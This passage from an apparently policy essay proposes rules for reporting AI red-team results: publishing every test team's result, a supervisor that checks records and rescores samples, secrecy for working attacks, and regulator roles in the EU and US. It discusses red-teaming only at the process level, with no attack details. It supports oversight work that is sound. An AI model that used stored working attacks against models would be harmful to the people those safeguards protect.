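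The line on other tests is meant to stop a developer from publishing only its best result. In the earlier example of four teams testing one model, a single team's result had a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points. If Firm A hired five such teams and published the lowest rate, that rate would be about 7 points too low on average, even if every team worked honestly. Firm A should publish all five results or their average.

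The supervisor would compare the summary with the full record and sign an attestation that they matched. It could also rescore a random sample of responses, since a developer may have made an honest mistake with its judge. Once Firm A had repaired a weakness and its testers had confirmed the repair, the supervisor could let the firm publish the attacks for other researchers to study. Attacks that still worked would stay secret, but the public summary would include the number of them.

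The supervisor would hold working attacks on every major model, and thieves and foreign governments would want them. It could reduce this risk by inspecting the most sensitive records on the developer's premises and keeping only its notes. Its staff would need enough skill to notice a misleading record, and it would need rules to stop them from taking a job at a company they had just inspected.

The EU's AI Office could take this role for models sold in Europe. The United States has no regulator with a clear duty to do so, and an auditor under the Accord would be a weaker substitute because the developer chooses and pays it. Until Congress creates such a regulator, the six companies could at least agree to publish the same fields and give their auditors the right to say what is missing. Readers could then see whether Firm A and Firm B had tested the same harms with the same effort, and would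 know to ignore the 16-point gap if not.
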